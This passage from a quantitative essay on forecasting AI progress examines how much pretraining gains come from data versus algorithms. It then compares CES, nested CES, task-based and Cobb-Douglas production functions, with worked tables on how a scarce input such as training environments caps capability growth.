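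Epoch AI isn't fully convinced, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data (training data that AI models generate) still found very fast progress. The rival explanation is that a few algorithms save more compute at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Some readers attributed the part of the historical gain that their study left unexplained to better data, but Fogelson, a coauthor, replied that the study doesn't claim this.

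Ho's 2024 study also tried to split the gain. It found that most progress was "data-augmenting", meaning that models needed less data to do equally well. Cunningham and colleagues cite this to argue that data won't become a bottleneck, but Epoch AI calls it consistent with better data causing most of the progress, which would make good data more important. The finding fits both interpretations because a model needs fewer tokens if its algorithm learns more from each one or if the tokens themselves are better. Small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the finding.

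### An experiment that separates the two

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a version of the test that Millidge proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one open model recipe and one public text corpus. They trained models from scratch on combinations of recipe and corpus, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and measured performance on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2 and the 2025 recipe was OLMo-2. The 2019 corpus contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the 2025 corpus was drawn from the wider web and filtered for text likely to improve a model.

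Moving from the oldest to the newest corpus reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, or about 1.51 per year, and the same move for recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7, or about 1.24 per year.

The two factors can't be multiplied, although the write-up describes the gains as mostly independent. Their product is 44, but when the experimenters changed both recipe and corpus, they measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. Data's share of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale therefore depends on the order of the changes. It is 92% if the corpus is improved first and 52% if the recipe is.

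When an input's measured contribution depends on the order in which the inputs are added, credit can be divided using the Shapley value, which averages the contribution over every possible order. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used it to divide progress in image classification among compute, data and algorithms. Applied to the figures for language models, it gives data a share of 72%.

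That share could be too high or too low for the largest models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from a carefully filtered corpus. The experiment also couldn't detect the benefit of model improvements that mainly make very large training runs possible. On the other hand, nearly all the corpora were selected from the same web scrape, and the experiment included no synthetic data, expert-written data or environments, on which labs now spend heavily.

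The results also depend on the test. The Pile, a corpus that includes medical papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the 2019 corpus. Its advantage was broad coverage, which a multiple-choice test in everyday English hardly measures.

A rougher breakdown gives data a lower share. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about 600 times less to train. The post splits the 600-fold reduction into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware, and 8-fold from better data. If hardware and tuning are left out, data accounts for 56% of the remaining gain on a logarithmic scale. The post offers the breakdown only as a plausibility check, and the 8-fold figure for data is a guess.

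For pretraining, then, half to three quarters is a reasonable working range for data's share. No comparable experiment exists for reinforcement learning.

### Modeling data the way forecasters model compute

In May 2026, Bradley proposed splitting the efficiency term into algorithms and data, and modeling data spending the way forecasters already model compute spending. Forecasters usually write compute as dollars spent times FLOP per dollar. Data would be dollars spent times data per dollar, so a lab can get more data by raising its budget or by finding cheaper ways to produce it. Millidge guesses that spending on data grows at about the same rate as spending on compute, by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, though he says he lacks the evidence to be sure.

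In growth rates, the split is

g_A = g_a + η·g_D

where g_A is the growth of measured efficiency, g_a the growth from algorithms alone, and g_D the growth of data. The elasticity η (eta) is the percentage by which effective compute rises when data rises by one percent. Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so a threefold gain is ln 3, or 1.10.

Suppose that data grows 3.5-fold a year, which matches Millidge's guess about spending if prices stay the same. If measured efficiency triples each year, its logarithm rises by ln 3 = 1.10. If data accounts for 72% of that rise, it contributes 0.72 × 1.10 = 0.79, and algorithms contribute the remaining 0.31, a factor of 1.4 a year. Since the logarithm of data rises by ln 3.5 = 1.25 a year, η is 0.79/1.25 = 0.63.

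The table repeats this calculation for both ends of the range of efficiency estimates. The last column shows how fast measured efficiency would grow if data growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year and nothing else changed.

| Measured efficiency gain per year | Data's share | Gain from algorithms alone | η | Measured gain if data slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 1.7 | 0.44 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 72% | 1.4 | 0.63 | 1.8 |
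| 10 | 50% | 3.2 | 0.92 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 72% | 1.9 | 1.32 | 3.3 |

A one-number forecast would keep the first column's rate in every case. The last row looks doubtful because an η of 1.32 implies that 1% more data would improve a model more than 1% more training compute, and that a lab making the best use of its budget would spend more on data than on training runs. The tenfold figure or the 72% figure may be too high, or effective data may have grown more than 3.5-fold because each dollar bought better data.

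A "doubling time for data" also needs a definition, because it could refer to spending on data, the amount of data, or data's contribution to effective compute. In the second row, spending doubles every 6.6 months, but the contribution to effective compute doubles only every 10.5 months. If experts also raised their prices by 20% a year, the amount of data would grow 2.9-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, and its doubling time would be 7.8 months. A forecaster who used the growth in spending as the growth in data's contribution would estimate a 3.5-fold gain each year instead of 2.2-fold.

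The most serious mistake is to add data to the capability production function without removing its contribution from measured efficiency. With the second row's numbers, efficiency and data together should multiply effective compute by 3 a year, but counting data twice makes it 3 × 2.2 = 6.6. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4 to 5 times a year. At 4.5 times, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year when data is counted once and 30-fold when it is counted twice. The double count would shorten the time needed for Davidson's four orders of magnitude from 3.5 years to 2.7.

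Modelers can also double count compute. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that labs use around 20% of their compute to generate data. A modeler can count that compute as an input to making data or count the finished data as an input to capability, but shouldn't also include the same FLOP in T.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example in which a lab buys more chips, but the larger cluster reaches only 40% of its theoretical speed, where the old one reached 60%. Engineers then restore utilization to 60%. A forecaster who assumes constant utilization has already included their work in the growth of compute, so also calling it a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would count it twice.

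Synthetic data could count as either algorithms or data, because the method that generates it is an algorithm and the output is data. Either choice works if the modeler applies it consistently, but it affects the model's predictions for the period after AI automates research. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many improvements to a corpus by training models on different versions. Those gains should count as output of the research production function, so they would speed up along with algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering pretraining text gives only a one-time boost, and that labs could more easily increase the supply of data for later training.

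The growth formula has limits as well. It adds the two contributions, although the experiment's joint gain was well below the product of the separate gains. It also keeps η constant, as in a Cobb-Douglas function. If data and compute are complements, η rises as data falls behind compute, so the slowdowns in the table's last column are too small.

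## Choosing the formula that combines the inputs

A constant η is only one of several assumptions a modeler could make about how data and compute combine. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) argues that data deserves its own place in the production function and writes Y = f(K, L, D, A), for capital, labor, data and technology, but doesn't specify the form of f. A forecaster has to choose a form, because it determines what happens when one input falls behind the others.

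### Formulas that treat all inputs alike

Let P be pretraining compute, Q reinforcement-learning compute, D text and R environments. Each is relative to its level in a base year, so all four start at 1. The simplest candidates are

Cobb-Douglas: Y = P^a₁ · Q^a₂ · D^a₃ · R^a₄

CES: Y = [a₁P^ρ + a₂Q^ρ + a₃D^ρ + a₄R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Leontief: Y = min(P, Q, D, R)

where the weights a₁ to a₄ add up to 1. In the Cobb-Douglas function, an input's weight is the percentage by which capability rises when that input rises by one percent, and it stays the same however scarce or plentiful the input becomes. In the Leontief function, only the scarcest input counts. The CES function covers the cases in between, but its single exponent forces the same σ on every pair of inputs. If σ is 0.5 between compute and environments, it must also be 0.5 between pretraining compute and reinforcement-learning compute. There's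 no good reason to expect that. A lab might make up for a smaller pretraining run with more reinforcement learning and still be unable to train on tasks it doesn't have.

### A nested CES for training inputs

Nesting solves this by combining the inputs in stages. One inner CES combines the two kinds of compute into an index K, another combines text and environments into an index H, and an outer CES joins the two indexes:

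K = [bP^ρ₁ + (1−b)Q^ρ₁]^(1/ρ₁)

H = [cD^ρ₂ + (1−c)R^ρ₂]^(1/ρ₂)

Y = [aK^ρ₀ + (1−a)H^ρ₀]^(1/ρ₀)

The nested form needs three weights and three exponents, and each exponent has its own σ. The single CES needs three free weights but only one exponent.

The table compares the formulas in three cases where a lab increases two of its four inputs 16-fold and keeps the other two constant. All weights are equal, and the elasticities are illustrative.

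| Formula | RL compute and environments × 16 | Both kinds of compute × 16 | RL compute and text × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested by kind of input (inner σ = 2, outer σ = 0.5) | 6.3 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Nested by training stage (inner σ = 0.5, outer σ = 2) | 6.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Single CES, σ = 2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Single CES, σ = 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Leontief | 1 | 1 | 1 |

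With equal weights, the last four formulas give the same result no matter which two inputs grow. Only the nested formulas give different results for a lab that expands its reinforcement learning properly and one that just buys chips.

The grouping is also an assumption. The second row pairs pretraining compute with text and reinforcement-learning compute with environments, then lets the two training stages substitute for each other. It differs from the first row when a lab buys reinforcement-learning compute and text, because the lab then has no new tasks to use the chips on and no pretraining chips to process the text. A 6.3-fold gain seems too generous in that case. Grouping by kind of input requires weak separability, meaning that the rate at which reinforcement-learning compute replaces pretraining compute can't depend on how many environments the lab has. This condition is doubtful,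 so a careful modeler would run both groupings.

Economists already use nested functions to model AI, though usually for the whole economy. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) combines human labor and AI capital in an inner CES, with σ above 1, and then combines the result with physical capital.

### When each task needs its own mix

Even a nested formula has only one number for environments, although legal environments may do little for a model's coding. A task-based formula gives each task i its own environments Rᵢ and its own weight aᵢ:

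yᵢ = [aᵢK^ρ + (1−aᵢ)Rᵢ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

AI can do the task once yᵢ reaches a threshold θᵢ. Compute has no subscript because one training run serves every task.

Suppose compute and coding environments both grow 16-fold while legal environments stay the same. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, capability yᵢ rises 16-fold for coding and 1.9-fold for law. If both thresholds are 10 times the starting level, AI can do the coding but not the legal work. A model that averaged the two stocks of environments would show environments growing 8.5-fold and capability rising 11-fold, and would wrongly predict that AI could do both. Transfer of skills from coding to law would shrink this error, so the task-based form also needs an estimate of transfer.

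*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a task-based form for the research production function. AI can perform a share f of research tasks and only humans can do the rest. If L is the number of human researchers and X is AI labor in researcher-equivalents, the best allocation of both gives

Research output = [f^(1/σ)·X^ρ + (1−f)^(1/σ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is a two-input CES function whose weights depend on f, so the weight on AI grows as models improve. The formula holds while f is at most X/(L+X). Above that, there is so little AI labor per automated task that humans go back to doing some of those tasks.

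With human labor L = 1, AI labor X = 100 and an elasticity of substitution σ = 0.5, research output is 4.0 times what the humans would produce alone if AI can do half the tasks. Increasing AI labor tenfold then raises output by only 1%. If AI can instead do 90% of the tasks, output is 55 times the human-only level with X still at 100.

A formula with fixed weights would not account for this kind of change, which may already be happening. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

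### Where algorithmic efficiency enters

Effective compute multiplies compute alone by efficiency. Once data is in the formula, better algorithms could stretch either input:

Y = [a(A_K·K)^ρ + (1−a)(A_H·H)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A_K is compute-augmenting efficiency, which lets a lab reach the same capability with fewer chips, and A_H is data-augmenting efficiency, which lets it do so with less data. If the two are always equal, they factor out as a single multiplier in front of the brackets.

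In a Cobb-Douglas function, a gain in the efficiency of either compute or data multiplies output Y by a constant. With σ below 1, it matters a great deal which input becomes more efficient. Suppose compute has grown tenfold since the base year and data hasn't grown, with σ = 0.5 and equal weights. A further tenfold gain in compute efficiency then raises Y by 9%. The same gain in data efficiency raises it 5.5-fold, and a gain in both raises it tenfold. Compute-augmenting progress also makes data relatively more valuable, because it adds to the input the lab already has in excess.

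Published models disagree on the placement. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, call algorithmic efficiency capital-augmenting, since economists count software as capital. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, put it in front of both compute and data:

F = A·[αC^ρ + (1−α)D^ρ]^(γ/ρ)

Multiplying the rest of the formula by algorithm quality, A, assumes that a shortage of data can't reduce the benefit of a better algorithm. This is a strong assumption that is easy to make by accident.

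The finding that most progress was data-augmenting comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which parameters and training tokens each have their own efficiency factor, growing exponentially with time. The point estimates imply that data efficiency doubled about every nine months and parameter efficiency only about every 12 years. Neither rate was statistically significant on its own, but the combined rate was. The two estimates were negatively correlated, so fits with faster growth in one tended to have slower growth in the other.

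Ho and colleagues also tried variants in which progress changes the exponents of the scaling law, which is closer to what Gundlach and colleagues later found for the move from LSTMs to Transformers. These variants predicted held-out results about as well as the preferred model, so we can't tell from the historical record where A belongs, or even whether it should be a multiplier.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning may need separate efficiency factors too. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose compute costs add up, so that overall efficiency follows

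1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

This is itself a CES function with σ = 0.5. If the two processes start equally efficient, a tenfold gain in one raises overall efficiency only 1.8-fold. They use the formula to explain how AI could cause a temporary spurt by speeding up one kind of algorithm while another limits overall efficiency.

### What changes with the capability scale

Y so far has been on the effective-compute scale, where ten times as much of every input gives ten times the output. Nobody observes capability on that scale. Researchers observe losses, benchmark scores and time horizons, and each of these might be a different increasing function G of the same Y. The slope of an equal-output curve is then

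(G′(Y)·∂Y/∂K) / (G′(Y)·∂Y/∂H) = (∂Y/∂K) / (∂Y/∂H)

G′ cancels, so the curves and σ are the same on every scale. (Loss falls as capability rises, but the minus signs cancel too.)

Returns to scale and growth rates depend on how capability is measured. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates from Epoch AI which imply that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's ECI score. For a model that starts at 150, that is a 10% increase in the score. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI, which the same improvement multiplies by about 3 million.

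Douglas and Verstyuk found a milder version of this in real data. AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while their index of machine-learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, even though the same field's researchers and computers produced both. Other factors, such as AI's growing share of all computing, may explain some of the gap.

A modeler therefore can't carry an elasticity from one scale to another without converting it. On the e^ECI scale, the elasticity of capability to training compute is about 6.5, and a one percent rise in capability is worth 0.15% to 0.3% more AI researchers. On a scale where capability doubles whenever effective compute does, the compute elasticity is 1, and a one percent rise in capability is worth 1.0% to 2.0% more researchers. The product of the two elasticities, which determines the strength of the feedback loop, is the same on both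 scales. Combining elasticities from different scales would make that product wrong by a factor of 6.5. Whether capability is accelerating does depend on the scale. If the ECI score rises in a straight line, e^ECI grows exponentially, while the percentage growth of the ECI score slows.

Economists have a similar problem when they observe a firm's revenue but not its physical output. *On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions* (2022) shows that revenue data can identify at most σ and the ratio of certain weights in a CES, but not returns to scale. A CES fitted to benchmark scores should include a free exponent for returns to scale, like γ in Zhang and Zhang's formula. *Inter-firm Heterogeneity in Production* (2024) cites a 1967 result that omitting this exponent can substantially bias the estimate of σ.

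All this assumes that the measures rank models in the same order. If one model predicts web text better and another writes better code, loss and a coding benchmark measure different outputs, and each output needs its own production function.

### Weights need a base year

A CES weight of 0.5 can be interpreted only if the modeler states the baseline against which each input is measured. Suppose a lab has 10^26 FLOP of compute and 100,000 environments. If the modeler measures compute in units of 10^25 FLOP and environments in units of 10,000, both inputs equal 10. With ρ = −1 and equal weights, a one percent increase in compute then raises capability by 0.5%. If the modeler instead measures compute in units of 10^24 FLOP and keeps ρ and the weights the same, compute equals 100, and the same increase raises capability by only about 0.09% for the same lab.

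The problem gets worse when the modeler varies σ to see how much it matters. If the modeler changes σ from 0.5 to 2 and leaves everything else alone, the effect of one percent more compute rises from 0.09% to 0.76%. The comparison was meant to isolate σ, but it also changes how important compute is at the start.

The remedy is normalization, which means dividing every variable by its value at a stated baseline. According to *Elasticity of substitution and general model of economic growth* (2025), Olivier de La Grandville introduced the idea in 1989 to compare economies that differ only in σ. *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models* (2021) shows that standardizing the inputs leaves the estimated σ unchanged and makes the weights easier to interpret.

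In *Factor-Biased Efficiency Gains from Exporting* (2024), the normalized weights equal each input's share of spending at the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues show that this is because a firm that minimizes costs under constant returns spends on each input in proportion to its output elasticity. In the nested formula, *a* would be compute's share of the training budget, and *b* would be pretraining's share of the compute budget. If labs misjudge what their inputs are worth, these shares reflect only the labs' beliefs.

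Changing the base year has the same effect as changing the units. If σ is 0.5 and compute grows tenfold between 2024 and 2026 while environments don't grow, a compute weight of 0.5 in 2024 becomes 0.09 in 2026. Anyone who borrows a weight from an older paper has to make this adjustment.

### Whether Cobb-Douglas should be the default

Cobb-Douglas became the usual choice partly because the alternatives were awkward to work with. Klump, McAdam and Willman write in *The normalized CES production function* that empirical and theoretical uncertainties long hampered the use of other elasticities of substitution, and that normalization is a promising way to resolve many of them.

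Douglas and Verstyuk defend Cobb-Douglas for AI research because it has few free parameters, and a few decades of annual figures are too little data to estimate many. For the same reason, they fix the exponent in advance. Research organizations pay about 80% of their value added to employees, which leaves 0.20 as the exponent on compute. Compute doubled about every two years, so with an exponent of 0.20 its contribution to output should double about every ten years, which is close to the observed doubling time for papers and patents.

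That's a neat result, but it's little evidence about substitution, because researchers and computers both increased throughout the period. The formula's implications for a shortage are hard to believe. With these exponents, a lab that lost half its researchers could make up for them with 16 times as many computers, and a lab that lost nine tenths could do it with 10,000 times as many. Knowledge work has steps that all have to happen, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and interpreting the result, and more computers don't obviously help with all of them.

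Similarly, extra compute in training helps only if data is plentiful. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, points out that more compute allows a more complex model, which is more likely to mistake random fluctuations in its training data for real patterns.

These arguments make a σ below 1 plausible, but they don't show that it's far below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that research tasks are complements and uses a σ of 0.61 in its calibration. Cunningham and colleagues think the right function for research isn't obvious, because it depends on how humans and AI systems differ. They describe the main attempt to measure substitution between researchers and experiment compute as inconclusive.

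Zhang and Zhang write training loss as the sum of a compute term and a data term, and set ρ to −0.2 to match scaling laws. But in Hoffmann and colleagues' law, one term contains parameters and the other contains tokens, and compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. Replacing parameters with compute therefore puts data into both terms. Even if ρ is −0.2, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.83, which is much closer to Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) than to Leontief (σ = 0).

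Modelers will struggle to choose between these values using past data. With equal weights, ten times the compute and no new data raises output 3.2-fold under Cobb-Douglas, 2.8-fold with σ at 0.83 and 2.1-fold at 0.61, and noise in benchmark scores could easily hide such differences. With 10,000 times the compute, the increases are 100-fold, 15-fold and 2.9-fold. A forecast that takes compute far beyond data therefore depends heavily on the value of σ, which past data barely constrain. A modeler without a direct estimate should at least run the forecast with σ at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

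## How one scarce input limits growth

If the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1, a lab that keeps adding one input while another stays fixed will eventually gain almost nothing from adding more. The CES function gives both the upper limit on output and how quickly the gains shrink.

### The ceiling

Take the two-input CES again, with compute K and environments R measured relative to a base year:

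Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Suppose R stays at 1 while K grows without limit. When ρ is negative, K^ρ shrinks toward zero as K grows, so the compute term vanishes from the brackets and leaves

Y → (1−a)^(1/ρ)

where 1−a is the weight of the input that doesn't grow. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the compute | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
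|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 15.3 | 32 |
| −1/3 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 1.9998 | 2 |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ when σ is close to 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the formula to AI research and lists a ceiling of 1,024 for ρ = −0.1, which corresponds to σ ≈ 0.91. Increasing σ from 0.83 to 0.91 therefore raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024. Nobody has measured σ for AI training precisely enough to distinguish these two values.

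Output also approaches a high ceiling very slowly. At ρ = −1, the lab starts at half the ceiling and needs 9 times its starting compute to reach 90% of it. At ρ = −1/3, it needs 57 times its starting compute to reach half the ceiling and about 22,000 times to reach 90%. At ρ = −0.2, reaching even half the ceiling takes about 14,000 times the starting compute.

The weights matter as much as σ. With ρ at −1/3, the ceiling is 1,000 if environments have a weight of 0.1, but only 1.4 if their weight is 0.9. Since normalized weights are base-year spending shares, freezing an input that accounted for a tenth of the budget limits growth much less than freezing one that accounted for most of it.

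### Ceilings with more than two inputs

This example uses the single CES from the previous section, with ρ = −1/3 and a weight of one quarter each on pretraining compute, reinforcement-learning compute, text and environments. If only environments stop growing, output can rise to at most (1/4)^(−3) = 64 times its starting level. That limit falls to 8 times if text stops growing too, and to (3/4)^(−3), or about 2.4 times, if only pretraining compute grows.

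The combined weight of all the inputs that stay fixed limits how much output can grow. A lab that raises three inputs 1,000-fold but leaves environments unchanged gets 29 times the output, compared with 2.1 times if it raises only pretraining compute 1,000-fold.

In the nested version, the ceilings at each level multiply. Suppose environments stay at 1 while text and both kinds of compute grow without limit. The index of text and environments then has a ceiling, and the whole function's ceiling is a multiple of it. With equal weights and ρ = −1/3 at both levels, the overall ceiling is 8 × 8 = 64, the same as in the single CES. If text and environments are harder to substitute for each other, with ρ = −1 between them, the overall ceiling falls to 2 × 8 = 16. If σ between them is 2, there is no ceiling, because enough text makes up for any shortage of environments. A modeler could easily choose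 σ = 2 without realizing that it removes the limit.

### Inputs that grow at different rates

An input rarely stops growing altogether. More often it just grows more slowly than the others. For small changes, the growth rate of output is a weighted average of the growth rates of the inputs:

g_Y = s_K·g_K + s_R·g_R

Here s_K and s_R are the shares of its budget that a cost-minimizing lab would spend on each input. From the CES formula,

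s_K/s_R = [a/(1−a)]·(K/R)^ρ

If compute outgrows environments and ρ is negative, this ratio falls toward zero. The share of environments then approaches 1, and output's growth rate approaches that of environments. The same holds for any number of inputs, so long-run growth approaches the rate of the slowest-growing input.

The table shows how long this can take. In it, compute grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and environments grow 1.5-fold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration. The inputs have equal weights, and ρ is −1/3.

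| Year | Compute | Environments | Share of environments | Current yearly growth of output | Output | Output under Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.6-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 91 | 3.4 | 75% | 2.0-fold | 11 | 18 |
| 6 | 8,300 | 11 | 90% | 1.7-fold | 66 | 308 |
| 9 | 757,000 | 38 | 96% | 1.6-fold | 276 | 5,400 |

Output can never exceed 8 times the current stock of environments, so the ceiling rises with that stock, by half each year. Under Cobb-Douglas, the shares of compute and environments stay at 50% each, and output keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) were above 1, the share of compute would approach 100% and output growth would approach 4.5-fold a year.

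Economists know the case of σ below 1 as Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Computers are an example. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti show in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that the share of American private-sector income paid to computers rose to only about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

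### O-rings and weak links

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gave an early and influential account of production in which one bad component ruins the rest. He took the name from the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, making a product takes n tasks, and a worker's skill q is the fraction of the product's value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. Expected output is

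E(y) = k^α · (q₁ · q₂ · … · q_n) · nB

where k is capital, α is its exponent, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Within one production chain, a firm can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

If a product takes ten tasks and every worker has a q of 0.9, the product keeps only 35% of its potential value. Perfecting nine of the tasks raises that to 90%, and it can't go higher unless the tenth improves. Perfecting the tenth task adds 4 percentage points when the other workers are at 0.9 but 10 points when they are perfect, so firms with skilled workers bid the most for other skilled workers. Small differences in skill therefore become large differences in output, which Kremer offers as one reason that some countries are so much richer than others.

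This model multiplies the qualities together instead of combining them in a CES function with a negative ρ, and the limit exists because q can't exceed 1. It most resembles a training pipeline where mistakes destroy value, such as when a faulty grader rewards wrong answers. The CES function fits better for quantities, such as the number of environments.

*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* applies the idea to whole economies. A problem at any point in a chain of complementary inputs can sharply reduce output, and the model easily generates 50-fold differences in income between countries. It also treats consumer goods as highly substitutable, so it combines weak links at one stage with easy substitution at another, much like a nested CES.

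In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model automation in an economy of many weak-link tasks, with σ below 1. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines eventually do almost every task, but growth settles at a steady rate and capital's share of income levels off at about one third. Workers continue to earn about two thirds because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

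Automation raises output in this model mainly by concentrating a fixed number of workers on fewer tasks. Even automating everything might not remove the limit, because some essential process may be hard to improve for physical reasons. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face thermodynamic limits.

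### How large the limits might be

Jones and Tonetti put numbers on weak links. If tasks that make up a share s of all costs become infinitely productive and the output of every other task stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

[1/(1−s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the CES ceiling again, since −1/ρ equals σ/(1−σ) and 1−s is the weight of what remains.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
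|---|---|---|---|
| Software, about 2% of GDP | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work, taken as a third of GDP | +19% | +50% | 3.4-fold |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6-fold | 20-fold | 8,000-fold |

Using an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti report that infinitely productive cognitive work could add 18% to GDP, though the formula gives 19%. The result depends heavily on σ, and also on the assumption that nobody moves to the remaining tasks.

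*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops that second assumption in its model of AI research. If AI can do a share f of research tasks, and human researchers move to the others, the most research that L researchers can produce with unlimited AI labor is

L·(1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

If workers move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, the ceiling rises by a further factor of 1/(1−f), where f is the share of tasks automated. This increases the exponent on 1/(1−f) by exactly 1. With σ at 0.5 and 95% of tasks automated, the ceiling is 400 times the human-only level, compared with 20 times if workers don't move. Comparing published ceilings therefore requires checking whether each one assumes that workers move.

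Some historical evidence suggests that weak links matter. Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while the machines doing the already automated tasks improved as fast as they did. They find that the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor and capital can't explain. In this account, better machines drove growth because firms kept finding new tasks for them.

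The 87% figure is sensitive to its assumptions, though. Jones and Tonetti estimated automation rates by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. Halving those rates reduces the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than workers from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The loss also depends on σ, and is 57% when σ is 0.1 and 134% when σ is 0.5. A 134% loss would mean that productivity fell after 1950.

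The projections also depend on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If every industry improves as fast as the computer industry did, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. These figures come from a preliminary draft dated March 2026.

Critics have mostly objected to the assumed pace of automation. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a version of the same paper, because it assumes automation will come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to economists' view that weak links seriously constrain growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) agrees that growth could accelerate,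 but only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, attribute the limit on growth to physical production. They use a nested CES production function in which AI easily replaces people in work that can be done remotely, but the output of that work complements physical production. In one simulation, the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, yet wages still level off some time after AI has replaced every worker in the remote sector. If the two kinds of output were substitutes, wages could grow without limit even with physical production fixed.

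None of these models includes an estimate of σ for AI training. They are a reason to take the possibility of ceilings seriously, but a σ of 0.3 for the whole economy is weak evidence about whether compute can replace environments. Davidson, for instance, argues that such ceilings are probably too low for AI research.

### What raises or removes a ceiling

Output has no ceiling if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1 or more. At exactly 1, however, output grows slowly if the growing input has a small weight. With a weight of 0.1, a tenfold increase in output takes 10^10 times as much of that input.

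The output ceiling rises in proportion to the scarce input, so doubling the number of environments doubles the highest output that any amount of compute can reach. The incentive to find more environments also increases sharply as compute grows. At ρ = −1/3, if compute grows 1,000-fold while the number of environments stays fixed, one more environment can replace 10,000 times as much compute as it could at the start. A lab would then pay very high prices for environments or try to have AI models make them. Holding the scarce input fixed is therefore a strong assumption, and a modeler should be able to explain why more spending wouldn't increase it.

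Doubling data-augmenting efficiency doubles the ceiling, just as doubling the number of environments would, but compute-augmenting efficiency does not change it. Forethought notes that, similarly, more efficient algorithms can let AI researchers run more experiments on the same number of chips.

Reducing the share of tasks that need the scarce input also raises the ceiling. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, this happens as AI learns more research tasks, with no change in the number of people. With σ at the paper's value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times the human-only level when AI can do half of all research tasks and about 370 times that level when it can do 90%.

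### When a ceiling is too distant to matter

Forecasters usually care about a particular milestone, so the ceiling matters less than the extra input needed to reach that milestone. The table shows how much compute must increase to produce a given increase in output when environments stay fixed and weights are equal.

| Increase in output | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = −0.2 (ceiling 32) | ρ = −1/3 (ceiling 8) |
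|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 3-fold | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| 5-fold | 25 | 54 | 205 |
| 7-fold | 49 | 177 | 10,600 |
| 8-fold | 64 | 300 | Never |

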